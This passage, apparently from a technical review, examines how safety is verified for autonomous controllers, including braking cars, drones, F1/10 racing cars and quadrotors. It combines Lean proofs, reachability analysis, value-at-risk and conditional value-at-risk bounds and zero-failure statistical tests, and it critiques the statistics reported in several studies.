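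| Example | Confidence | Lower bound, all scenes simulated | Lower bound, some scenes proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 99.8% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone in wind | 99.9% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Neither example contains a trained network. The car's simulated camera returns the true distance plus random noise, and conventional programs control both vehicles. The Lean proofs cover only simple code without loops, so the tool would have to treat a neural controller as a black box and test it by simulation.

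### Emergency braking

The car must stay more than 5 meters behind the vehicle ahead. Three sensors measure the distance, and the system uses the median. The simulated radar sometimes fails when the vehicle ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes fails in rain or snow.

If the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 meters wide and the weather is good, radar and laser are both accurate to 0.1 meters under the assumed contracts. The middle of the three sensor readings lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them, so it is also accurate to 0.1 meters, whatever the camera returns. This argument covers 35% of scenes.

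The researchers proved that the control program brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. They combined the proof for the covered scenes with simulations of the uncovered ones to get a lower bound of 95.59% for the distance measurement. The bound for the whole car is therefore 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%.

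This bound applies only to a car that starts from rest at a sufficient distance and never exceeds 5.4 meters per second, about 19 kilometers per hour. Even then, it allows up to one failure in 18 runs.

The improvement over 91.55% is also doubtful. When the researchers simulated all kinds of scenes, the distance measurement broke its contract in 220 of 3,594 completed runs, or 6.1%. In the other test, it did so in 197 of 3,643 completed runs from the uncovered scenes, which becomes 3.6% overall when the covered scenes are counted as successes. The 6.1% and 3.6% rates should agree, because both describe the same car in the same mix of scenes, but they differ by more than five standard errors.

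The numbers would agree only if the covered scenes failed about 7.5% of the time, but the proof counts them as never failing. Perhaps the simulated sensors don't meet the contracts that the researchers assumed, or the two tests differed in some other way.

This discrepancy accounts for nearly all of the gain. If the failure rate in the direct test had also been 3.6%, the test's lower bound for the whole car would have been about 94.4%, only 0.2 percentage points below the result with proofs.

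### A drone in wind

The drone inspects a corridor and must stay more than 1 meter from the wall and the floor. While it is far from them, it must also keep approaching, so that hovering in place does not count as success. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera with motion sensors, then uses the smaller of the two resulting distances to each surface.

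The control program lowers the maximum approach speed as the drone gets closer, reaching zero when the estimated distance is 3.2 meters. The researchers assume position errors of at most 0.3 meters when satellite reception is good and the wind is within the limits for the camera system and the motors. Under these assumptions, they prove that the drone stays clear.

None of the 1,752 direct runs failed, so by the zero-failure rule the failure probability is at most 0.39% at 99.9% confidence. In the version with proofs, the tool drew 3,718 scenes, found that the proof covered 1,980, and simulated the other 1,738. Checking whether the proof covers a scene takes hardly any time, because reception and wind are known from the start.

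The simulated 47% of scenes had no failures either, which limits their failure probability to 0.40%. The covered scenes contribute no failures by assumption, so the overall limit is

$$0.47 \times 0.40\% \approx 0.19\%.$$

The whole gain comes from this factor of 0.47. The researchers simulated about as many scenes as before, but they now have to allow for failures in only about half of all cases.

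The result therefore depends heavily on the sensor guarantees. If position errors exceeded 0.3 meters in just 1% of the covered scenes, and the drone failed each time, the failure probability would rise by 0.53 percentage points, almost three times the reported limit. The simulations would miss these failures because the tool skips the covered scenes. Running a small sample of those scenes directly would check the assumption with little computation.

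A manufacturer can measure a radar's accuracy under stated conditions and publish it, but it is harder to predict the conditions under which a perception network will work. The researchers who tested TaxiNet, for example, discovered its weaknesses only by running it.

### What has to be tested again after a change

Contracts could save work when engineers replace one component of a vehicle. The evidence for the other components might remain valid, so the engineers would only have to test the new one. Vin and colleagues did not test this, since both of their vehicles kept the same design throughout.

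Proofs carry over to a new vehicle because they hold for every possible run, but simulation results are less reliable there, since they describe only the runs that the old vehicle produced. Suppose a distance sensor breaks its contract in 1% of runs at short range and 5% at long range. If the old controller kept the car at short range in 90% of runs and at long range in the rest, the measured failure rate would be 1.4%. A more cautious controller that keeps the car at long range in half of runs raises the rate to 3%, even though the sensor is unchanged. To reuse the old result, the engineer must either check that the new controller leads to similar situations or reweight the old runs.

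The proofs now take little time to redo. The researchers spent considerable time writing the braking proofs by hand, but for the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. Each statement is generated from the contract and Lean checks the proof, so an error by the AI can't make a false statement pass.

In the MetaDrive study, a new route made of the same kinds of road needs no new runs. A new specification requires only scoring the recorded runs again, as long as the recordings contain the quantities it uses. Retraining the network invalidates all the runs, because the same network drives on every kind of road.

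## Small racing cars: severity of failure and transfer to the track

Most of the tests so far counted failures in a simulator. Counting failures this way doesn't distinguish a car that passes a centimeter too close to a wall from one that hits it head-on, and the count may be different for a real vehicle. Researchers have studied both problems with the F1/10 (or F1TENTH), a racing car about a tenth of normal size. It can reach 40 miles per hour and uses lidar to measure its distance from the surrounding walls.

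### Proofs and crashes in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer the car through a right-angled turn between two hallways at up to about 2.4 meters per second. The network received lidar distances and returned a steering angle ten times a second. A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but twelve of the networks used only 21. Six of these were trained with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later version designed to make training more stable.

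The researchers used Verisig, a reachability tool, to try to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 meters of a wall during a seven-second run. They cut the 20-centimeter range of starting positions into slices 0.5 centimeters wide and analyzed each separately. If that failed, they tried thinner slices.

The proof succeeded for seven of the twelve networks. Each slice took 1 to 2.4 hours on average, for a total of roughly 42 to 115 processor-hours per network. With 41 rays, the analysis covered 98 of 100 slices for one of two networks, at 3.3 hours per slice, and did not finish for the other. With 61 rays, it did not finish for either of the two networks.

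Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of this time. The lidar was harder to analyze because a ray near a corner may hit one wall or another, depending on the car's exact position. The analysis has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions. They made ten runs with each of the twelve networks while most reflective surfaces were covered, and ten more with each while they were uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the 0.3-meter clearance in the proof.

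| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 DDPG networks with a proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG networks without | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 TD3 networks with a proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3 network without | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

When a ray bounces off a reflective surface, the lidar reading looks as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The lidar model in the proof did not include these faults. Covering the reflective surfaces did not eliminate the faults completely, and the remaining ones also caused the crashes in the covered hallway.

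With the surfaces covered, the networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%, so the proof made no visible difference. The researchers nevertheless conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in these runs. With the surfaces uncovered, one of the networks with a proof crashed in all ten runs.

How hard a network was to verify may be a better guide to its safety on the track than whether the proof succeeded. The five networks that passed with 0.5-centimeter slices were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed 0.2-centimeter slices were safe in only 2 of 20. The training algorithm could also explain this difference, since the first five were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG.

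Once the researchers knew the cause, they could reproduce the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays around the turn. They retested four of the networks this way, and these were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs. The order matches, but ten runs are too few to check the percentages. Even ten safe runs out of ten would show only that the crash probability is at most 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also tried to train a network to cope with missing rays, but did not succeed.

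### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) measures how badly the car fails as well as how often. It uses the robustness value, as in the lane-keeping maps. Here, that value is the car's smallest distance to the wall during a run minus the required distance. The cost $Z$ of a run is the robustness value with its sign reversed, so a positive cost means a failure.

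Two measures summarize the costly end of the distribution. The value-at-risk is the cost that a share $\beta$ of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost of the worst $1-\beta$ share:

$$\text{VaR}_\beta = \min\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge \beta\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_a \left(a + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-a,\,0)]}{1-\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a car has to stay at least 30 centimeters from the wall, and two controllers drive ten runs each. In eight runs, both have robustness values of 30, 28, 25, 22, 20, 18, 15 and 10 centimeters. In the other two, controller A has −2 and −4, while controller B has −2 and −30. Both fail in 20% of runs, but A never gets closer to the wall than 26 centimeters, while B hits it.

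At $\beta = 0.8$, the value-at-risk is −10 centimeters for both, because eight of the ten runs had costs of −10 centimeters or less. The conditional value-at-risk, the average of the two worst costs, is 3 centimeters for A and 16 for B. A negative value-at-risk at level $\beta$ means that at least a share $\beta$ of runs pass, but it does not measure how bad the remaining runs are.

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) introduced this use of risk measures, and *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) applied it to four neural lane keepers in CARLA.

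### Bounding the risk from samples

Ten runs describe only themselves. To bound the true value-at-risk with confidence $1-\delta$, Cleaveland and colleagues sort the costs of $N$ runs and read off the value at a higher level, $\beta + c_N$, where

$$c_N = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{\pi^2N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

With 50,000 runs, $\beta = 0.9$ and 95% confidence, $c_N$ is 0.016, so the bound is the 91.6th percentile of the sampled costs.

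The $N^2$ in the formula makes the bound hold simultaneously for every sample size, so the tester may stop at any time. The sequential lane-keeping tests had no such guarantee. If the tester fixes $N$ beforehand, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. For 300 runs, that bound is roughly the 22nd-highest cost.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe a simpler bound. The costs of the $N$ runs are sorted from lowest to highest, and the bound is the cost in position $\lceil (N+1)\beta \rceil$. For 300 runs and $\beta = 0.9$, this is the 30th-highest cost. A new run's cost stays within the bound with probability at least 90%. As with the lane-keeping maps, this probability is an average over the possible sets of 300 runs, so it can be lower for a particular set.

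The conditional value-at-risk also depends on costs that may be too rare to appear in the sample, so its bound requires a known maximum cost $b$. If $z_1 \le \dots \le z_N$ are the sorted costs and $z_{N+1} = b$, the bound is

$$b - \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{i}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}-\beta\right).$$

In effect, this moves a small share of the probability from the lowest costs to $b$, the assumed maximum. With 50,000 runs the share is 0.55%, which makes up 5.5% of the worst tenth. With 300 runs it is 7.1%, which makes up 71% of the worst tenth.

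Cleaveland and colleagues print this formula with $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ swapped. They are easy to confuse because some works, such as *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), use the parameter for the size of the tail. The printed formula would average over the worst 90% of runs and normally give a result below the value-at-risk. The reported results are all above it, so the calculations probably used the correct formula. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives a more general family of bounds that includes this one.

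### Which controller copes with a faulty lidar?

For the F1/10, the researchers trained six new networks with an ideal lidar that had only small random errors. They tested each network with three lidar models: the ideal one, one missing five of the 21 rays for the whole run, and one that a generative network had learned from real lidar data. They ran each combination 50,000 times, for 900,000 runs in total. The table shows the conditional value-at-risk in centimeters at $\beta = 0.9$ and 95% confidence.

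| Network | Training | Ideal lidar | Missing rays | Learned lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDPG | −8.0 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | TD3 | −4.4 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | DDPG | −3.0 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| 4 | DDPG | −7.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 | TD3 | −5.6 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 6 | TD3 | −4.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

With the ideal lidar, all six networks look safe and network 1 looks best, but with the learned lidar all six have a positive risk and network 1 ranks second to last. The rank correlation between these two columns is −0.09, so the ideal simulator did not help in choosing a network. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls such a change of ranking between simulation and reality a performance flip.

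The crude model with missing rays did much better. Its ranking of the controllers had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the learned lidar. A tester who knows the main fault may therefore be able to choose a controller without a very realistic model of that fault.

Network 4 shows why the size of failures matters. With missing rays, it had the lowest value-at-risk of the six networks, 2.6 centimeters, but only the third-lowest conditional value-at-risk. With the learned lidar, it ranked fourth on both measures. Its worst runs with missing rays were therefore some indication that it would perform poorly with a different lidar.

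The learned lidar is still a simulation, so the researchers checked it by comparing the networks' steering commands on simulated and real lidar data from the straight part of the hallway. The two distributions differed by 0.9 to 2.4 degrees on average, depending on the network, compared with 2.0 to 7.9 degrees for the other two models. The researchers did not drive the real car with the new networks. However, all three TD3 networks did better than all three DDPG networks with the learned lidar, and TD3 networks also did better on average in the uncovered hallway in 2019.

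### An underwater vehicle

The second test used a simulated underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline. If the vehicle leaves a safe range of distances from the pipe, it has to return within a time limit. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four networks on a simplified, partly linear model, each with a different safe range. They ran each network 5,000 times on that model and 300 times in a detailed physics engine, which is too slow for large samples.

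| Network | VaR, simple model | VaR, physics engine | CVaR, simple model | CVaR, physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

This time the simple model ranked the networks correctly by conditional value-at-risk. But it missed the severe failures of network 30, which looks safe on every measure except the conditional value-at-risk in the physics engine.

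The physics-engine figures can't be the 95% bounds the researchers describe. With 300 runs, $c_N$ is 0.161, so the formula requires the cost at a level of 1.061, which does not exist. At $\beta = 0.9$, the formula requires at least 889 runs. The conditional figures are also doubtful. If $b$ were the same for all four networks and made up 71% of each figure, the figures would probably not differ as much as they do. They are best read as descriptions of the 300 runs.

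### From one system to another

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried to bound the risk in a changed system using the risk in the original one. Suppose that the two systems start from the same state with the same random events, and that their states never differ by more than $\Delta$. The robustness value is a distance, so it can fall by at most $\Delta$. This gives

$$R_{\text{changed}} \le R_{\text{original}} + \Delta$$

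for both risk measures. If one controller's risk is lower than another's by at least $2\Delta$ in the original system, it is also no riskier in the changed one.

It is hard to find a small $\Delta$. One method bounds how much each part of the loop can amplify an error. If these bounds let the gap between the two systems grow by 10% plus 1 millimeter per step, the gap can reach 7.9 meters over the 70 steps of the seven-second hallway run. A second method assumes that the whole loop is stable enough to keep the gap bounded at all times, which is hard to guarantee for a neural controller.

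In the experiments, the researchers measured the gap instead. They ran the car 5,000 times with missing rays and again from the same starts with the learned lidar, then recorded the largest gap $\Gamma$ in each pair of runs. The bound becomes

$$R_{\text{changed}} \le R_{\text{original}} + R(\Gamma).$$

This requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, which is true of the conditional value-at-risk but not of the value-at-risk. Suppose two costs are each 1 with probability 8%, never at the same time, and otherwise 0. At $\beta = 0.9$ both have a value-at-risk of 0, but their sum is 1 in 16% of cases, so its value-at-risk is 1. The researchers report this bound for both measures, but the theorem supports it only for the conditional value-at-risk.

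The bounds are very loose. For network 6, the conditional value-at-risk with missing rays was 7.8 centimeters and the risk of the gap was 155 centimeters, giving a bound of 163 centimeters. The direct estimate with the learned lidar was 10.3 centimeters. Across the six networks, the bound was 11 to 21 times the direct estimate. One reason is that two safe runs can still be far apart, for example if one car turns slightly later than the other.

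For the underwater vehicle, the bound for network 10 was 13.0, which would allow serious failures, while the physics engine gave −4.4.

The researchers suggest that the bounds are still useful for ranking controllers. For the car, the bounds correctly placed networks 6 and 5 in the top two, but put network 2 last when it was third best. The results with missing rays gave a better ranking without this extra step.

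Measuring the gap also requires runs of the changed system, and the researchers acknowledge that a tester can use those runs to estimate the risk directly. Nobody can repeat a run on a real car with exactly the same random events. The researchers did not use any of these results to retrain a controller, but they suggest doing so in future work.

### Racing controllers since 2025

Recent work has made proofs with lidar more practical. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, analyzed an F1/10-type car that uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading from lidar and a conventional controller to steer. They measured the network's errors in recorded runs instead of modeling individual lidar rays. They then divided the car's possible states into regions, used conformal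 inference to bound the error in each region, and ran a reachability analysis that assumed the largest error allowed by each bound.

The method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the regions, as in the Bonferroni correction, but the shares can be unequal. In a simpler test with the underpowered hill car, using seven regions gave reachable sets 21% narrower than those from bounds that varied only with time. The region-based error bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. The analysis took 256 hours with regions, compared with 48 for the time-based bounds.

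Studies of learned racing controllers often report far too few runs to compare safety. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares five controllers over five laps each. Their averages range from 0.2 to 1.2 collisions per lap, or from one to six collisions per controller. If collisions occur independently, two equally safe controllers would differ by at least this much about one time in eight.

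*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) has a broader evaluation, with five-lap races on 21 simulated tracks, one of them mapped from a real track in Munich. Other studies focus on transfer to hardware. The policy in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) drove a small car on three physical track layouts without retraining. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained to overtake cars facing the wrong way avoided twice as many head-on collisions on small-scale hardware as one trained on ordinary overtaking.

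In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) ran a larger test on a real F1TENTH car. They first trained a network to race, and it learned to drift through corners. They then trained it further to regain control of a skidding car. In simulation, this network recovered from 109 of 294 starting states. A network trained only on recovery recovered from 94, and Stanley, a conventional steering rule, recovered from 38.

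The starts formed a regular grid that the researchers had widened until no controller could recover from its corners, so the 37% recovery rate is not a satisfaction probability. They write that no formal guarantee is available for a learned controller, but the ordinary sample-size rules would give a statistical guarantee if the researchers drew the starts at random from a stated distribution.

Before moving to the real car, the researchers fitted 29 simulator parameters to recorded driving and retrained the network with small random changes to the tires and controls. They then replayed recorded commands to put the car into one of three skids and let the controller take over. The exact 95% intervals below are calculated from their counts.

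| Skid | Learned controller | 95% interval | Stanley | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 30 | 88–100% | 21 of 30 | 51–85% |
| Medium | 28 of 29 | 82–100% | 4 of 30 | 4–31% |
| Hard | 15 of 30 | 31–69% | 0 of 30 | 0–12% |

The learned controller was clearly better in all three skids, but Stanley is a weak baseline because it kept the speed constant and could not brake. The test also left out the sensor faults that caused the crashes in 2019, because the real car received its position from a motion-capture system in the room.

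These runs show that the controller works on a real car, but not how accurately the simulator predicted its success rate. To measure that, the researchers would have to simulate the same three skids, with the same variation in speed and rotation, and compare the simulated recovery rates with the real ones.

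## A quadrotor controller trained and tested in alternation

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds the whole training process around a statistical test, whereas the racing-car study left retraining to future work. A network learns to fly a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and then has to complete a large number of new random runs without a failure. If any run fails, the researchers train the network on the failures and test it again. If none fails, they widen the range of starting states and continue. This produces a controller and the region of starting states for which it passed.

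Unlike the evaluation stages on Racetrack, which used rough measurements, this method makes the network pass a strict test before each enlargement.

### What the drone has to do

The drone's state has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, angle (roll, pitch and yaw) and rotation rate. The network reads the state and sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second. The drone has to fly to a given point and hover there, and no quantity may exceed its limit during the run.

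| Quantity | Limit in either direction |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 4 m |
| Vertical position | 2.5 m |
| Velocity along each axis | 5 m/s |
| Roll and pitch | 1.5 radians (86 degrees) |
| Yaw | π radians (180 degrees) |
| Rotation rates | 2 radians per second |
| Thrust of each rotor | 15 newtons |

A run also fails if its total reward falls below a floor, so staying within the limits is not enough.

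The specification contains no obstacles. The researchers later flew the real drone in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 meter cage, where it could hit a wall without breaking the 4-meter limit.

### The first region

Training needs a starting region in which the task is known to be possible. Curcio and colleagues get one from a linear model of the drone near hover, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, and a linear controller, $a_t = F s_t$. The region is an ellipsoid:

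$$\Omega = \{\, s : s^\top P s \le 1 \,\}.$$

A convex optimization program finds $F$ and $P$ such that no state in $\Omega$ breaks a limit and the value $s^\top P s$ falls at every step, so a drone that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and settles into a hover. This is proven only for the linear model without wind or other disturbances.

With two variables, position and speed, $P$ might have diagonal entries 4 and 0.25. The ellipse then extends to 0.5 meters and 2 meters per second. A start at 0.3 meters and 1 meter per second gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so it lies inside. A start at 0.4 meters and 1.5 meters per second gives 1.20 and lies outside.

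### The loop

1. Draw random starts from the region and keep a small representative set for training.
2. Train the network on this set. Set the reward floor slightly below the network's worst result on it.
3. Test the network on fresh runs from starts drawn uniformly from the whole region. If any run fails, add the failures to the training set and return to step 2.
4. If no run fails, accept the network and the region. Lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat the training and testing.
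5. If training finds no network that passes on the longer axis, go back to the last accepted network and leave that axis fixed. Continue with the other axes in turn until all 12 are fixed.

Step 2 uses an evolution strategy, which changes the weights at random and keeps track of which changes help. For each of $m$ random vectors $\zeta_i$, the program simulates two copies of the network, one with its weights shifted in the direction of $\zeta_i$ and one with them shifted the opposite way. Their scores are $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$. A score is the average total reward minus penalties for broken limits, measured on the training runs that currently go worst. The program then moves the weights in the direction

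$$g = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (h_i^+ - h_i^-)\,\zeta_i.$$

If the controller scores 450 with one weight raised by 0.5 units and 430 with it lowered by the same amount, this pair contributes (450 − 430) × 0.5 = 10 to the sum, which pushes the weight up. The researchers first convert the scores to ranks to limit the influence of outliers. The method uses only the scores of complete runs, so it works with any simulator, but it requires a great many runs.

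They trained one network without disturbances and another with noise. For the second, the program multiplied every sensor reading by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5% and added errors of about 1% of the thrust limit to the thrusts. The sensor noise is therefore smallest when the readings are close to zero, as they are in a hover at the target, although a real position sensor doesn't become exact there.

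### No failures, with a much larger region

Both networks passed the test on an enlarged region that the researchers describe as 224.04 times the size of the original. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, passing this zero-failure test means, at 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs from the region fail. For the network trained without noise, the certified reward floor was 459.86.

The researchers ran the same check on four controllers trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC. They also applied the whole method to the cart-pole, a system with four state variables in which a cart has to balance a pole. The table shows the share of runs that broke a limit.

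| Controller | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region | Cart-pole, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, both versions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 8.58% | 18.69% | 20.20% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 5.26% | 14.95% | 7.20% |
| SAC with penalties for broken limits | 47.62% | 54.05% | 7.06% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 14.60% | 40.65% | 8.35% |

The training curves of all four SAC controllers had leveled off at similar rewards, so the curves did not show that one controller would fail three times as often as another.

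The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because only its networks were trained on the failures found in testing. Training them also took far more computation. The quadrotor network took 14.33 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 14,000 core-hours, and the version with noise took about 32,000 core-hours. The SAC controllers took about 10 hours each on what the researchers describe as a single high-end core.

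The results do show that ordinary training rarely produces a controller that can pass such a test. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the underlying method, tested 25 ready-made controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, and only six passed. To find out whether the evolution strategy itself matters, researchers would have to give SAC the same failures to train on and a comparable amount of computing time.

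### How much larger is 224 times?

The method tries to maximize the region's volume, so the factor of 224 is presumably a ratio of volumes. Volume grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If every axis of the quadrotor's ellipsoid grew by the same factor, that factor would be

$$224.04^{1/12} \approx 1.57.$$

The cart-pole's region grew by a factor of 6.14, which over four dimensions is also $6.14^{1/4} \approx 1.57$ per dimension. The quadrotor's growth factor is 36 times as large only because the drone has more state variables. In both cases, the network can start about 57% further from its target state along a typical axis.

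The two regions also come with different guarantees. A proof covers every start in the original region, though only in the linear model. The certificate for the enlarged region allows 1% of runs to fail, and 1% of that region's volume is 2.24 times the volume of the entire original region. A network could therefore fail from every start in the original region and still satisfy the certificate. Curcio and colleagues also report a test on the original region with no failures, which rules this out if they tested the final network.

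### Many attempts at the same test

The correctness proof in *SMC-ES* applies the 1% risk of a false pass only to the last test. But the loop keeps retraining and retesting the network until it passes, so the last test is always a pass. Near the largest region that the network can handle, controllers that are slightly too unsafe may get many opportunities to pass by chance.

Each test has up to a 1% chance of passing an unsafe network, so the chance of at least one false pass in $k$ tests can approach $k$%. Curcio and colleagues do not state how many tests they ran. If the region grew along every axis at least once, they ran at least 13, one for the original region and one per axis, not counting any that failed. For 13 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is up to 12%.

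*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) describes a remedy. The permitted error shrinks with each attempt so that the errors of all attempts together never exceed $\delta$, however many there are. The number of clean runs required in attempt $k$ is

$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 k^2}{6\,\delta} \right\rceil.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, the first test needs 511 runs, the tenth 971 and the hundredth 1,432. The runs added by the correction take little compute compared with the training.

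The quadrotor test may already have been strict enough to allow for repeated testing. A zero-failure test at these settings needs only 459 runs, but Curcio, Mancini and Tronci state that passing their test takes well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a failure. A network that fails in 1% of runs completes 1,000 without a failure with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. At that rate, the total error stays below 1% for up to 231 tests. If the quadrotor study used tests of the same length, as its references to the earlier method suggest, repeated testing probably weakened its certificate very little. Reporting the number of tests and the runs in each would show whether this is true.

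### Which starts the test covers

The test samples starting states uniformly from the ellipsoid, and in 12 dimensions most of an ellipsoid's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking every axis by 5.6% halves the volume, so half the test runs begin in the thin outer layer that this removes. As a result, the drone typically starts displaced, tilted, moving and rotating all at the same time.

In ordinary use, a drone often hovers at one point and then receives a new target, so it starts away from the target but almost level and still. If the ellipsoid's axes line up with the state variables, a uniform draw puts the nine variables other than position this close to zero (jointly within a tenth of the region's extent) about once in 100 million runs. The test does include calmer states, because the drone reaches them later in each run as it settles into a hover. But the 1% applies to starts drawn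 uniformly, and the failure rate in ordinary flying could be higher or lower. To estimate that rate, an engineer would have to draw starts from recorded flights.

### Flights with and without a fan

Before flying the real drone, the researchers tested the controllers in Gazebo, a second simulator that the drone's manufacturer had configured to resemble the real one more closely. The two new networks and the linear controller from the first step each flew three runs through a series of target points, and all three performed about equally well.

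They then flew the same kind of course in the cage, where a motion-capture system measured the drone's state. The network trained with noise flew most smoothly and had the lowest average tracking error. The network trained without noise finished faster but strayed further from the course. The linear controller was slower. When the researchers switched on a high-power fan, both networks completed the course and the linear controller failed.

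This failure does not contradict the linear controller's proof, which assumes a linear model and no disturbances. The networks' certificates don't cover the fan either, because one assumes no disturbance and the other assumes small errors that change independently at every step, whereas a fan pushes the drone in a similar direction for many steps. The flights are evidence that the networks can handle a disturbance their tests did not include, but the researchers do not state how many flights each controller made, so readers can't estimate a failure rate.

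On the real cart-pole, the network trained with noise generally settled fastest. When the cart started 0.28 meters off target with the fan off, this network settled after 85 steps, the network trained without noise after 941, and the linear controller after 967. With the fan on, the linear controller settled after 118 steps, while the network trained without noise took the full 1,000.

Curcio and colleagues also tried the two networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the test only on the original region. Neither completed the quadrotor course in Gazebo, and one crashed. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving from simulation to a real machine, and propose using the region's size to measure readiness.

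The final networks trained for longer and on a larger region, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the improvement. Training a network for just as long on the original region would separate the two effects. The target points may also have taken the first-stage networks outside the region where they had passed the test. If the networks stayed inside that region, a certificate from one simulator did not hold even in another simulator.

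The paper names two limits of its method. Evolution strategies need more runs than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the step size for enlarging the region is hard to choose. Large steps may miss a possible enlargement, while small ones add rounds of training and testing.

### A guarantee from the training runs

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) obtained a guarantee for a simulated quadrotor without a separate test. The quadrotor flies through a tunnel with randomly placed cylinders. A neural network takes a depth image as input, which gives the distance to whatever is visible in each direction, and picks one of 25 short flight paths.

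Performance on the training courses is normally too optimistic, because training selects whatever happened to work on them. PAC-Bayes theory calculates how much to add to correct for this. It applies to a probability distribution over controllers, from which the drone draws one at random for each course. Let $P_0$ be a distribution chosen before seeing the $N$ training courses and $P$ the one chosen afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the courses,

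$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$C_{\text{new}}$ is the average cost on new courses, and $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost on the training courses. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far the final distribution $P$ has moved from the original distribution $P_0$. The correction is larger when the training data had more influence on the choice of $P$.

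The researchers first trained on 480 other courses, then drew 50 networks from the result and gave them equal weight in $P_0$. The KL term is largest, at $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, if all the weight ends up on one network. With 4,000 courses and 99% confidence, the correction is then 4.1 percentage points. Testing one fixed network on 4,000 fresh courses would require a margin of 2.4 points by the one-sided Hoeffding bound. Using the same courses to choose and to certify therefore adds at most 1.7 points to the margin and saves 4,000 runs.

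The researchers compared the bound with the average cost on 5,000 new courses. For the last two rows, they used a version of the formula that gives a tighter bound at low costs.

| Training courses | Bound at 99% confidence | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% |

The bound held each time. More courses tightened it but did not make the drone fly better. The comparison runs would support a slightly stronger guarantee on their own. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average cost of 18.43% over 5,000 fresh courses puts the true cost below 20.6% at 99% confidence.

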